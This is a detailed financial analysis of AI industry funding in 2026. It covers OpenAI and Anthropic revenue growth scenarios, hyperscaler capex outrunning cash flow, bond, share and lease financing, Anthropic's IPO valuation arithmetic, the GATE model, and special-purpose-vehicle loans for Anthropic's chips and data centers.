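If coding agents caused a single jump, combined growth should keep falling. You and Bye describe a typical path for a maturing industry, with yearly growth falling from 3x to 2x, then to 1.5x, and finally to 20% or 30%, as at large technology companies. Customers would still switch developers when new models came out, but this would add little to total revenue, and existing customers would stop multiplying their spending.

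If more jumps are coming, growth in 2027 should be uneven. Combined revenue could grow slowly for several quarters until a model is good enough for a new kind of work. It would then rise quickly, with much of the new money coming from outside programming.

| Growth from October 2026 to October 2027 | Combined annualized revenue in October 2027 |
|---|---|
| 1.5x, if the jump fades quickly | $195 billion |
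| 2x, if growth slows as in a maturing industry | $260 billion |
| 2.5x to 3.1x, the required range | $325 billion to $403 billion |
| 4.7x, if another jump repeats the growth of 2025 | $611 billion |

If revenue grew 2x per year, it would be 20% to 35% below the required range after one year, and developers would have to raise more money, slow their growth in compute or improve their margins. You and Bye suggest watching whether revenue passes $300 billion by August 2027. If it does and AI systems are still improving quickly, they expect AI to become a trillion-dollar industry eventually, even if progress stops at that point, because many potential customers would not yet have adopted the systems that already exist.

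### How long revenue could keep tripling

OpenAI and Anthropic together earn about one-thousandth of the world's economic output. If their revenue tripled every year, it would equal the world's current output in log 1000 / log 3, or about 6.3 years. You and Bye use this calculation to argue that within about six years, either growth will slow or AI will have transformed the economy. They do not offer it as a forecast. Sales are not directly comparable to economic output because they count some of the same money more than once. However, even a tenfold difference would move the date by only about two years, and this one would move it by much less.

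By the same arithmetic, revenue can pay for only a limited increase in training compute. At the recent pace, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies costs by about 6.5. If the two companies' revenue grew tenfold, to about 1% of world output, it could support 1.2 more tenfold increases in compute. At 10% of world output, it could support about 2.5. Supporting four would take more revenue than today's entire world economy. Developers could get further only if computing prices fell faster than they have so far, developers scaled up more slowly, or AI made the world economy much larger.

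## How far the cloud companies' own cash goes

For years, the five hyperscalers paid for their data centers almost entirely out of profits from advertising, software and cloud services. By the third quarter of 2026, capital spending exceeded operating cash flow at all of them except Microsoft.

### Why the first years needed little outside money

Search advertising and software subscriptions bring the hyperscalers steady cash. The companies had far more than they needed for construction and equipment, and they used much of the rest to buy back their own shares. Vanguard puts their combined capex at $97 billion in 2020 and $154 billion in 2023. Meta didn't sell its first bond until August 2022, according to Rijo's *AI's debt bill* (2026), and Alphabet carried very little debt. Even in fiscal 2024, new debt equaled 9% of the five companies' capex, according to FactSet (2026).

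A company that spends its own cash doesn't have to get a lender's approval, pay interest or issue new shares. The money still has a cost, because shareholders could have received it as dividends or buybacks, but nobody can demand it back if the investment fails.

Capex then grew much faster than cash. Vanguard puts capex at $241 billion in 2024, $416 billion in 2025 and $777 billion in 2026.

### The crossover forecast

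In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that capex at Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. It fitted exponential trends to data from the companies' quarterly and annual filings, covering the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026. Capex was growing about 70% a year and operating cash flow about 23%.

With capex growing 70% a year and operating cash flow growing 23%, the ratio of capex to operating cash flow rises 38% a year (1.70/1.23). Extrapolating back from the point where the two are equal puts capex at about 35% of operating cash flow in the second quarter of 2023. If the trends continued for a year after the two become equal, capex would be 138% of operating cash flow.

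The analysis counts only cash payments for property and equipment. It leaves out new finance leases (long leases that work much like buying with borrowed money) because a company pays little upfront.

The crossing date depends somewhat on the method. Starting the cash flow trend anywhere between the first quarter of 2022 and the second quarter of 2023 puts the crossing between the second and fourth quarters of 2026, and adjusting for seasonal patterns delays it by about a quarter. A bigger limitation is that Epoch AI does not model what the spending will earn. New data centers could raise operating cash flow growth well above 23%, or they could fail to earn back their cost.

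### The third-quarter results

The table compares the forecast with the companies' latest results. Oracle's quarter ran from June to August. Amazon's operating cash flow is its average over the past four quarters, and Microsoft's capex includes finance leases.

| Company | Operating cash flow | Capex | Free cash flow | Crossing on Epoch AI's trend | Capex plan for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
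| Amazon | About $42 billion | $75.9 billion | About −$34 billion | Mid-2026 | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $42.3 billion | $51.4 billion | −$9.1 billion | Early 2027 | About $200 billion |
| Meta | $32.8 billion | $34.9 billion | −$2.1 billion | Third quarter of 2027 | $135 billion to $145 billion |
| Oracle | $23.1 billion | $28.5 billion | −$5.4 billion | Already crossed | $90 billion to $95 billion (year to May 2027) |
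| Microsoft | – | $45.2 billion | Positive | Third quarter of 2028 | About $170 billion |

The four companies with negative free cash flow had a combined shortfall of about $50 billion. Microsoft could have offset that only if its operating cash flow had roughly equaled its entire revenue of $92.3 billion. The companies' combined free cash flow had therefore turned negative by the third quarter, as Epoch AI forecast, and possibly a quarter earlier.

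*现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026), a Chinese account of Amazon's call with analysts, gives the company's quarterly capex. Amazon's operations brought in $168.3 billion over the past twelve months, 29% more than a year earlier, but its free cash flow was minus $42.4 billion, according to Newsroom America's *Amazon Posts Record 13.9% Operating Margin as AWS Sales Jump 39%* (2026). Its operating margin in the same quarter was its highest ever.

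Free cash flow at Alphabet and Meta turned negative earlier than their trends suggested. Part of the reason may be temporary for Alphabet. *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) reports that unpaid customer bills, inventory, taxes and similar items absorbed $17.4 billion of cash in the quarter. Without them, Alphabet's free cash flow would have been about $8 billion. Over the past twelve months it was still positive, at $19.7 billion.

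That total will probably fall further. Alphabet needs to spend another $63 billion to $73 billion in the fourth quarter to meet its plan. To break even for the whole of 2026, it would need operating cash flow of about $68 billion to $78 billion in that quarter, compared with $42.3 billion in the third.

*Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Meta's quarter included billions of dollars in legal settlements. *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives Meta's free cash flow and its capex plan, which includes payments on finance leases.

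Oracle's position is weaker than its free cash flow suggests. The results in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Oracle Q1 FY2027* (2026) imply operating cash flow of $23.1 billion on revenue of $19.3 billion. The extra cash probably came from customers who paid in advance, and Oracle won't receive that money again when it provides the computing. 龙's *甲骨文电话会* reports that some customers now prepay or supply their own hardware, and Oracle expects such arrangements to keep its net cash capex at or below $70 billion in fiscal 2027.

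Microsoft spent less than analysts had predicted, partly because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, expects free cash flow to remain positive through June 2027 (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*).

### How large the gap could become

Capex will rise again in 2027. Amazon expects a significant increase, and *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026) puts Alphabet's capex at $300 billion. That figure may come from analysts, because Alphabet has promised more detail with its next results. Vanguard shows a consensus forecast for the hyperscalers' combined capex of about $1.1 trillion in 2027, then $1.1 trillion to $1.2 trillion a year through 2030.

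If capex levels off in this way, cash flow can catch up with it. Suppose the five companies' operating cash flow is $700 billion in 2026, a rough projection from their latest results. How much outside money they need then depends on how fast that cash flow grows.

| Growth in operating cash flow | Total shortfall, 2026 to 2030 | First year that cash covers capex |
|---|---|---|
| 13% a year, as at Alphabet in the first nine months of 2026 | $840 billion | After 2030 |
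| 23% a year, Epoch AI's trend | $460 billion | 2029 |
| 29% a year, as at Amazon over the past twelve months | $310 billion | 2029 |

These amounts leave out dividends, buybacks and debt repayments. They also rely on analysts' consensus forecasts, which have been much too low before. Forecasts of AI capex for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech’s AI spending is catching up with its cash flow* (2026). If capex grew 70% in 2027 instead of the 42% analysts expect, and cash grew 23%, the shortfall would be $460 billion in that year alone.

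Even the consensus forecast would be a slowdown for AI developers. OpenAI and Anthropic have been tripling or quadrupling their compute spending each year. With hyperscaler capex growing 42%, they could keep up that pace only by taking a rising share of the new capacity or by renting more from other companies.

### Bonds, shares and leases

The hyperscalers have filled the gap mostly with debt. New borrowing rose from 9% of capex in fiscal 2024 to 32% in the year to mid-2026, which brought their total debt to about $700 billion, according to FactSet. Alphabet sold $28.7 billion of notes in the third quarter and has also sold a 100-year bond. Amazon has borrowed in US dollars, Canadian dollars and Swiss francs.

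Meta sold $15 billion of dollar notes in early November 2026 and €9 billion of bonds a week later. Investors placed a record €53 billion of orders for the euro bonds, so Meta had no trouble finding lenders, but longer loans cost it more. It pays 4.3% a year on the euro bonds due in 2031 and 6.4% on those due in 2065, and 7.5% on some of the dollar notes. Rijo estimates that Meta now owes bondholders about $109 billion.

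Three of the companies have also sold shares. Alphabet arranged to raise $84.75 billion in June 2026, the largest share sale by a listed company. About $45 billion of that, including $10 billion from Berkshire Hathaway, was for general purposes such as AI capex. Alphabet is selling the other $40 billion gradually, mainly to cover taxes on employees' stock awards, which frees cash for data centers. Meta has sold $37.5 billion of new shares and prepared to sell up to $60 billion more. Oracle raised $5 billion from shares in its last fiscal year and plans to raise about $40 billion from debt and shares in the current one.

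Leases are a less visible source of funding, because the landlord does the borrowing. A hyperscaler does not record a lease as debt until the lease begins, so a commitment to rent an unfinished building stays off its balance sheet. FactSet counted about $820 billion of such commitments in July, more than the five companies' total debt. Oracle's commitments, with terms of 15 to 19 years, were almost three times its capex plan for the year. Meta has also put a data center project into a separate company that borrows the money to build it.

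### Credit ratings and the cost of borrowing

A negative outlook is a rating agency's warning that it may lower a company's credit rating, usually within about two years. It would not change the interest Meta pays on bonds it has already sold, because their rates are fixed. But investors might pay less for those bonds, which would raise their yield, and Meta would have to offer a similar yield on new bonds.

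The direct cost would be small at first. If Meta had to pay half a percentage point more on its next $50 billion of bonds, its interest bill would rise by $250 million a year, compared with operating income of $13.0 billion in the third quarter alone (Meta, 2026). But that income was 37% lower than a year earlier, and a company whose debt is rising while its profit falls is more likely to be downgraded. Because some of the bonds run for decades, Meta would also pay the higher rate long after the chips it bought had worn out.

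Oracle is much closer to a rating that would limit its borrowing. S&P cut its rating to BBB− in July, one notch above speculative grade, or "junk". Moody's rated it one notch higher, with a negative outlook. FactSet expected a matching cut by Moody's to lower the price of Oracle's bonds just as the company needed to sell more. A fall to speculative grade would be worse, because many funds and insurers cannot hold much debt with that rating.

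### Whether they can keep paying

The optimistic view is that these companies have used little of their ability to borrow. In July, the four larger ones each had total debt of about a year of EBITDA (profit before interest, taxes and depreciation) or less. Together they owed a little under $600 billion, so their combined EBITDA was at least that much. Borrowing another half a year of EBITDA would raise at least $300 billion. That would cover about two thirds of the $460 billion shortfall in the middle scenario, and their earnings are growing. At 6% interest, borrowing the full $460 billion would cost about $28 billion a year, while Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together earned about $128 billion of operating income in the third quarter alone.

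The cloud companies could also end the cash shortage by building less. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, chooses to keep building because he expects AWS, Amazon's cloud business, to grow more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Customers are using the new capacity: in the third quarter, AWS's revenue grew 39%, Microsoft Azure's grew 48% and Google Cloud's more than doubled.

Pessimists think the companies have used up their cheapest money and that profits make them look safer than they are. The Next Web cites a Reuters analysis in which the five companies' yearly capex rises by $534 billion between 2025 and 2027, while their operating cash flow rises by $340 billion. Capex therefore grows by $1.57 for each extra dollar of operating cash flow.

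The cloud companies' profits do not yet reflect most of their capital spending. Alphabet spent $51.4 billion on capex in the third quarter but recorded only $8.4 billion of depreciation. If it kept spending at that rate, depreciation would eventually rise to nearly $51.4 billion a quarter. That is more than its current operating income and depreciation combined, so without further revenue growth its operating profit would disappear. Computing equipment has also grown from 43% of hyperscaler capex in 2022 to about 60% in 2026. Chips wear out sooner than buildings, so the companies will have to keep spending heavily just to maintain their current capacity.

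Shareholders have started to react. Alphabet's shares fell more than 11% after its third-quarter results, partly because search advertising grew more slowly. The fall erased over $280 billion of market value, more than three times the amount of its June share sale. Amazon's shares fell 7% the next day (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). When its share price falls, a company has to sell a larger stake to raise the same amount of money.

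The evidence favors the optimistic view for the next year or two, at least for the four larger companies. Oracle already depends on lenders and on its customers' advance payments. Beyond the next year or two, the outcome depends increasingly on whether AI developers can pay. Microsoft, Oracle and AWS have about $1.9 trillion of signed orders that they have not yet delivered, and FactSet warns that OpenAI and Anthropic account for a large part of the hyperscalers' business. If those two could not pay, the cloud companies would lose much of the revenue they are counting on to repay their debt.

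## What share prices assume about future revenue

OpenAI and Anthropic have no advertising or software business to pay for their data centers, so they have covered much of the gap between spending and revenue by selling shares. Anthropic had raised $126.8 billion from investors by June 2026, according to PitchBook. Shareholders receive no interest and cannot demand their money back, so a developer owes them nothing if its revenue arrives a year late. In return, they own part of the company's future earnings.

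A company's owners give up a smaller share of it to raise a given amount when its valuation is higher. To raise $81 billion, they would give up about 5% of a company worth $1.5 trillion, but 16% of one worth $500 billion.

### Anthropic's public offering

Anthropic first sold shares to the public on November 19, 2026, offering 980 million at $83 each, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, more than the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June (CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Both the price and the number of shares were higher than Anthropic had planned two days earlier.

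Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on the first day, valuing the company at roughly $1.75 trillion. *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) gives a lower valuation at the same closing price. The two valuations imply about 18.0 billion and 13.4 billion shares, respectively. The smaller count probably leaves out shares that employees and holders of convertible notes can still claim. Those people will also share in future profits, so the larger count is better for estimating what investors expect.

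Anthropic's public offering was the largest in history, and nearly all the money went to the company. Under the preliminary terms, existing shareholders were to sell only 23.6 million shares. If that number did not change, Anthropic received about $79 billion before fees, enough to cover its existing commitments for the year after September 2026. But if its compute spending keeps growing fourfold a year from the third-quarter annualized rate of about $40 billion, it will spend about $87 billion on compute over the next year, more than it received from the offering.

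The new shareholders have little say in how Anthropic spends their money. A special class of stock gives the founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a separate trust can elect a majority of the directors. The founders can therefore keep selling ordinary shares without losing control, as long as investors will pay enough for them.

### Turning a valuation into revenue

A share price implies a forecast of revenue, but only after an investor chooses four numbers: a future year, the return they require until then, the company's profit margin in that year, and its price-to-earnings ratio (its market value divided by its yearly profit). Let V be today's valuation, r the required return, n the number of years, P the price-to-earnings ratio and m the profit margin. The revenue needed in the future year is

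R = V × (1 + r)^n / (P × m)

Suppose Anthropic's investors want a return of 12% a year for four years. Suppose also that by late 2030 the company's growth will have slowed enough for it to sell for 25 times its profit, and that it will keep a quarter of its revenue as profit after tax.

| Step | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Value at the first close | – | $1.75 trillion |
| Value needed in late 2030 | 12% a year for four years | $2.75 trillion |
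| Yearly profit needed | Price-to-earnings ratio of 25 | $110 billion |
| Yearly revenue needed | Profit margin of 25% | $441 billion |

The answer depends heavily on the last two assumptions, and nobody knows either of them well.

| Profit margin in 2030 | Ratio of 20 | Ratio of 25 | Ratio of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | $918 billion | $734 billion | $612 billion |
| 25% | $551 billion | $441 billion | $367 billion |
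| 35% | $393 billion | $315 billion | $262 billion |

The formula also assumes that Anthropic issues no more shares. If it increased the number of shares by 5% a year to pay for computing, each share would represent a smaller fraction of the profit, and the $441 billion would rise to $536 billion.

Revenue of $441 billion is about 5.5 times Anthropic's annualized revenue in October 2026. To reach it in four years, revenue has to grow about 1.5x a year, much more slowly than the 2.5x to 3.1x a developer needs for sales to pay for fourfold annual growth in compute. Justifying the share price also requires a large profit, which a developer doesn't make if it puts all its gross profit into a bigger compute budget every year.

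If Anthropic spent half of the $441 billion on computing, about $220 billion a year, and chips improved 30% a year, it could buy about 16 times as much computing as it has now. Four more years at the recent pace would multiply its computing by 256. On these assumptions, revenue that justifies the share price would pay for about 1.2 orders of magnitude of growth in computing by late 2030, compared with 2.4 on the recent trend. Even this slower growth would leave only a quarter of revenue for staff, marketing and taxes, a smaller share than Anthropic now spends on everything except computing.

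### PitchBook's calculation

In June 2026, PitchBook did a similar calculation for Anthropic's earlier valuation of $965 billion. It used free cash flow instead of profit, required a 12% return, and assumed that cash flow would grow 3% a year after 2030. Under those assumptions, a company is worth about 11 times its yearly free cash flow (1.03 / (0.12 − 0.03)). PitchBook concluded that Anthropic would need $120 billion to $135 billion of free cash flow in 2030. That would take $345 billion to $450 billion of revenue if 30% to 35% of revenue became free cash flow.

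Scaled up to a valuation of $1.75 trillion, PitchBook's method requires revenue of about $625 billion to $815 billion. This is well above the $441 billion in the earlier calculation, mainly because PitchBook's method assumes slower growth after 2030. For an investor who wants a 12% annual return, paying 25 times profit makes sense only if profit can grow by nearly 8% a year indefinitely, or much faster for a while. If the investor expects Anthropic to be a mature company by 2031, a figure closer to PitchBook's is more appropriate.

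PitchBook also estimated what Anthropic would be worth in three scenarios.

| Scenario | Gross margin | Revenue in 2030 | Value in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bear | Below 35% | $150 billion to $200 billion | $180 billion to $290 billion |
| Base | 40% to 50% | $250 billion to $350 billion | $550 billion to $875 billion |
| Bull | 55% or more | $400 billion to $500 billion | $1.15 trillion to $1.65 trillion |

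Anthropic's first-day closing value was above even the range for the bull scenario. Its margin doesn't explain that, because the margin fell to 42% in the third quarter, within the range for the base scenario. That figure follows PitchBook's method, which subtracts all computing costs. PitchBook had called that quarter the real test of Anthropic's improving margin because the company started paying SpaceX full price for computing in July.

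Revenue growth explains most of the rise in Anthropic's valuation. Between late May and October, its annualized revenue grew from $47 billion to about $80 billion, or 1.7x, while its valuation grew 1.8x. Investors paid about 22 times annualized revenue in November, compared with 20.5 times in June, so they were about as optimistic per dollar of revenue as before.

### OpenAI's autumn round

OpenAI had more trouble raising much less money. In late October 2026 it was seeking up to $30 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, which was lower than it had first wanted. Investors from the United Arab Emirates and the investment firm Coatue led the round. *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* (Dina, 2026) describes it as a bridge to a public offering. AI shares then fell, some investors reduced their commitments, and OpenAI cut its target to about $20 billion (Dina,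 *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*, 2026).

OpenAI had secured about $11 billion for its funding round by the start of November and planned to approach wealthy individuals and family offices for more, according to HedgeCo.Net's *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026). The total had reached $15 billion by November 12, according to a CNBC report cited in 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). The round was still open on December 2. OpenAI had extended it, according to Pritchard's *OpenAI Struggles to Close Its $20 Billion Round* (2026). Kitson's *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation* (2026) reports that investors were still worried about the price.

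The shortfall doesn't threaten OpenAI immediately, because its reported reserves could last almost three years at the 2026 rate of spending, and the full $20 billion would add only about five months. The difficulty matters more as evidence about the price. Under the same four assumptions used for Anthropic, a $1.25 trillion valuation requires $315 billion of revenue in late 2030, or growth of about 1.6x a year from November's $50 billion. That is only slightly faster than Anthropic needs to grow. But OpenAI's revenue had been flat for two months, and the company is much further from a 25% profit margin, because it lost more than $1 for each dollar of revenue in the third quarter.

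The reduced valuation was still 47% higher than the $852 billion that PitchBook listed for OpenAI in June. Investors had become less willing to pay a higher price for OpenAI in particular, but they were still funding AI developers. Anthropic raised its $81 billion in the same month, on a day when US share indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026).

Selling shares is therefore least reliable as a source of money when a developer needs it most. If revenue falls behind plan, the developer needs more outside money, but investors also lower their forecasts. The developer must then sell shares at a lower price, or raise less and slow its expansion.

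### The case for spending far ahead of revenue

According to some economic models, investors may be far too cautious. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year. If AI could eventually do half of that work, having it one year earlier would be worth about $25 trillion, so spending trillions of dollars to speed up its development could make sense.

The Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, or *GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2025), turns this idea into a detailed simulation. In the model, a single planner divides the world's output among consumption, ordinary capital, AI chips and AI research. More computing and better algorithms allow AI to do a larger share of all tasks. That raises output, and the planner can invest some of the extra output in more computing. The planner chooses the path that gives households the most benefit from consumption over time, counting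 later benefits for less.

*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that, on the default settings, the best amount to invest in AI in 2025 was $25 trillion. This was about 24% of world output, and about 25 times what the world was spending on AI chips and data centers a year later. To earn 10% a year on $25 trillion at a profit margin of 25%, AI companies would need about $10 trillion of annual revenue, nearly 80 times the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026.

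The result rests on several strong assumptions:

- The planner knows in advance how much computing it takes to automate each share of the world's tasks.
- AI can do any task with enough computing, and physical work needs no extra equipment such as robots.
- Training data never runs short.
- One planner makes every decision for the benefit of everyone, so no company has to worry that competitors will take its customers.

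Some of GATE's other simplifications have the opposite effect. For example, it leaves out technological progress outside AI, which would make growth faster. GATE also includes a cost for expanding computing very quickly, so the $25 trillion figure partly accounts for the difficulty of building data centers.

Potlogea and Ho tried to bring the figure down. They first assumed that developers capture only a fraction of the benefits of their research, which barely changed the initial investment. They then added a 50% chance that AI could never do more than 30% of tasks. That lowered investment to 15% of world output, still many times the actual amount. They suggest other explanations for the gap, including future regulation, taxes, the cost of robots and investors' tendency to follow one another, but say they can't identify the main one. They treat the result as modest evidence that the world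 invests too little in AI.

The model can't support that conclusion. The same default settings produce economic growth of 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves consider extremely unlikely. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), which announced the model, calls the model's immediate jump in AI investment unrealistic and advises against reading the results as precise predictions. The economist Ben Golub praised the model in a review for Epoch AI, but pointed out that companies ignore the harms of AI as well as its wider benefits. If those harms include dangerous weapons or political instability, investing less could be better for society.

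Ho also co-wrote Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025), which calls the $25 trillion result dubious and argues that the returns to scaling are too uncertain for anyone to commit so much at once. A thousandfold increase in compute would cost at least a thousand times as much, and the hardware for the second phase of xAI's Colossus data center already cost nearly $10 billion. When OpenAI's Sam Altman tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip manufacturers reacted with disbelief.

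### Investing in steps

Epoch AI expects investors to fund tenfold increases in training compute one at a time. After each increase, the developer sells the resulting models, and investors look at the revenue before deciding whether to fund the next.

Suppose a project costs $1 trillion and has a 30% chance of producing AI worth $3 trillion to its investors and a 70% chance of producing nothing. The investors can spend the whole $1 trillion now, or they can spend $100 billion on a first step that shows whether the project will work, then spend the other $900 billion only if it will.

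| Outcome | All at once | In two steps |
|---|---|---|
| Success (30% chance) | +$2,000 billion | +$2,000 billion |
| Failure (70% chance) | −$1,000 billion | −$100 billion |
| **Expected value** | **−$100 billion** | **+$530 billion** |

The project is a bad investment if funded all at once but a good one if funded in steps, because funding it in steps gives a 70% chance of saving $900 billion. The technology, the odds and the payoff are the same either way.

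In practice the result of the first step is unreliable, because a developer can mistake one wave of adoption for lasting growth, or a slow quarter for the end of growth. If the result were wrong 20% of the time, the expected value would fall to $278 billion, which is still much higher than the expected value of spending everything at once.

Proceeding in steps also takes time. If the second step and the prize came two years later, and investors discounted them by 12% a year, the stepwise plan would be worth about $400 billion. If a competitor also took half the prize in those two years, the plan would be worth only about $44 billion. Developers that fear losing their place at the frontier therefore have a reason to take larger steps.

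With the two-year delay, a 30% chance of success and no competitor, spending everything at once becomes better when the prize is worth more than about $11 trillion, because waiting then costs more than a failed project. It also becomes better for the $3 trillion prize if the chance of success is above about 68%.

This helps explain why GATE's planner favors spending so much at once and investors don't. If successful AI were worth $30 trillion to the world, the planner would count all of it and should invest quickly, while a developer that expected to keep a tenth would count $3 trillion and should invest in stages. The case for funding AI far ahead of revenue therefore depends on how much of the benefit developers can keep, and competition between them reduces that amount.

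The share sales of 2026 fit the stepwise pattern. Investors gave Anthropic money for roughly another year of growth after seeing its revenue, and some of them reduced their commitments to OpenAI. Stepwise funding has not yet led to slow growth, however. Epoch AI predicted in its September 2025 article that compute growth would soon slow, but a year later Anthropic's compute spending was still growing about fourfold a year.

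Long contracts remove part of the protection that investing in steps provides. If the investors in the example had to commit half of the second step's money in advance, a failure would cost them $550 billion instead of $100 billion, and the expected value would fall from $530 billion to $215 billion. Anthropic's shareholders can decide every year whether to buy more shares, but the company has already committed to about $450 billion of payments through 2030. If its revenue disappoints, shareholders can lose no more than they invested, and the landlords and lenders who paid for the data centers would bear the rest of the loss.

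## How special-purpose vehicles and private credit fund data centers

Lenders who finance an AI data center can lose their money if the AI developer renting it goes bankrupt, but they earn only a fixed rate of interest if the developer succeeds. To make their loans safer, they often lend to a special-purpose vehicle (SPV), a company created for a single deal. The SPV owns the chips or the building and repays the lenders from the rent. If the developer stops paying rent, the lenders can take what the SPV owns, and the SPV has no other business whose creditors might also claim those assets.

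Much of the money is private credit, which means loans from investment funds and insurers rather than from banks or through public bond markets.

### A loan for Anthropic's chips

In June 2026, an SPV arranged to borrow $34.5 billion to buy Google-designed chips and lease them to Anthropic. Atlas SP Partners, part of the investment firm Apollo, set up the SPV, according to Quartz (2026). Atlas put in $800 million and became the SPV's owner, 张 reports in *以担保换订单！博通敲定Anthropic 350亿美元芯片大单，“AI闭环”越滚越多？*. Lenders therefore provide almost 98% of the SPV's $35.3 billion.

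Epoch AI describes how the deal works:

1. Anthropic commits to lease more than one gigawatt of TPU racks for five years.
2. Lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, over a little more than a year. They expect to have paid out around $24 billion by summer 2027.
3. The SPV buys the racks and leases them to Anthropic, which uses them in data centers supplied by Fluidstack.
4. Anthropic's rent pays the interest and repays the loan over five years.

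Lenders release the money in stages, so they never have much more at risk than the cost of the delivered racks. But they also earn less, because they have to keep the rest of the money available. 张 reports that some investors turned the deal down for this reason, and that some bidders couldn't see Anthropic's financial data before it filed to go public.

The rent has to cover at least the loan payments. Repaying $34.5 billion at an average interest rate of about 6% takes five yearly payments of about $8.2 billion. Each payment is 12% of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue and doesn't include the buildings or the electricity.

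The debt has three layers, or tranches, with different interest rates and different claims on the SPV's money.

| Tranche | Amount | Yearly interest | Order of repayment after a default | Broadcom covers losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above Treasury yields | First | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | First | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | After A1 and A2 | No |

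Broadcom develops the chips with Google and gains from every rack that Anthropic uses. It has promised to cover part of the lenders' losses, an arrangement called a backstop. Anthropic has grown quickly but has no long record of steady cash flow, so lenders charge less when Broadcom shares the risk.

The A2 rate is 2.75 percentage points below the B rate, which saves $660 million a year on $24 billion. Epoch AI treats this gap as the upper limit of what the backstop could be worth to investors, because A2 lenders are also repaid first. But the gap doesn't show whether investors would have lent the whole $34.5 billion at any reasonable rate without Broadcom. They lent only $4.5 billion without its backing. 张 reports that they paid 98 to 99 cents on the dollar for that debt, which would raise their return to about 9%, while Quartz reports that they paid full price.

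### Who loses money if Anthropic stops paying

If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the racks sold, according to Broadcom's quarterly filing. Taking over the lease makes sense if another customer wants the computing capacity. If the SPV sells the racks, the A1 and A2 lenders receive the proceeds until they are fully repaid.

Broadcom pays after a sale of the racks only if Anthropic has defaulted and the sale raises too little to repay the A1 and A2 lenders. It then pays whatever those lenders are still owed, which Capacity's *Inside the $35bn deal* (2026) describes as support for the chips' residual value. The B lenders are paid only after the A1 and A2 lenders, and Atlas is paid last.

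Suppose all the racks are in use from the start, the SPV repays a fifth of each tranche every year, and Anthropic defaults after two years. The SPV then owes $18 billion to the A1 and A2 lenders and $2.7 billion to the B lenders. Suppose also that the racks, which cost $35.3 billion, sell for 40% of that price.

| Result of the default | Amount |
|---|---|
| Proceeds from selling the racks | $14.1 billion |
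| Broadcom's payment to A1 and A2 lenders | $3.9 billion |
| Loss to A1 and A2 lenders | 0 |
| Loss to B lenders | $2.7 billion |
| Loss to Atlas | Its $800 million, less any income it had already received |

Broadcom would owe nothing if the racks sold for at least 51% of their original price, but it would owe $10.9 billion if they sold for 20%. The B lenders would lose nothing if the racks sold for at least 59%. The example ignores unpaid interest and the cost of the sale.

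Broadcom's exposure rises as racks arrive and falls as Anthropic pays rent. It peaks at $29 billion, slightly less than the $30 billion Broadcom supports, probably because Anthropic will have paid some rent before the last racks arrive.

Broadcom could afford the $10.9 billion payment, since its operations brought in $10.5 billion in the quarter that ended in early May 2026. But it had $66.7 billion of debt and only $19.6 billion of cash. The rating agency S&P judged the backstop slightly negative for Broadcom's credit. 张 reports that Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, was still wary of making such promises in March.

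The two conditions for a payment are also likely to occur together, because Anthropic would be most likely to default in a slump in demand for AI, when other developers would have spare chips and resale prices would be low. Broadcom's own chip sales would be falling too. TPU racks may be especially hard to sell, because fewer companies have software that runs on them than on Nvidia's chips.

### The buildings at Lake Mariner

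The SPV's loan pays for chips but not for the buildings that house them. For Anthropic's buildings, project companies have borrowed about $15.2 billion to build 1.43 gigawatts of server capacity at five sites.

Lake Mariner has 378 megawatts of that capacity. TeraWulf's subsidiaries borrowed $3.2 billion for it at 7.75%, and four companies divide the work and the risk:

- **TeraWulf** provides the site and the power connection, and has promised to pay whatever it takes to finish the buildings.
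- **Fluidstack** starts paying rent as TeraWulf delivers each building. Its first lease runs for ten years, and it can extend the lease twice by five years.
- **Anthropic** pays Fluidstack for the space and for installing and running its systems.
- **Google** supports Fluidstack's lease, and in return received rights to acquire TeraWulf shares.

If Anthropic stopped paying, Fluidstack would still owe rent to TeraWulf's subsidiaries. If Fluidstack couldn't pay either, Google could pay the missed rent and take over the lease, or make a termination payment that goes toward the loan. The lenders could also claim the buildings. TeraWulf would receive only what remained after the lenders were repaid.

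Google is a stronger company than Broadcom, yet the Lake Mariner loan costs two percentage points more than the A2 tranche. One reason is that Google's support for each building begins only when that building's lease begins. If construction stops halfway, the lenders have no tenant or Google support and depend on TeraWulf. Google's support also has limits and conditions. Epoch AI can't measure how much the support lowered the interest rate because every part of the loan has it.

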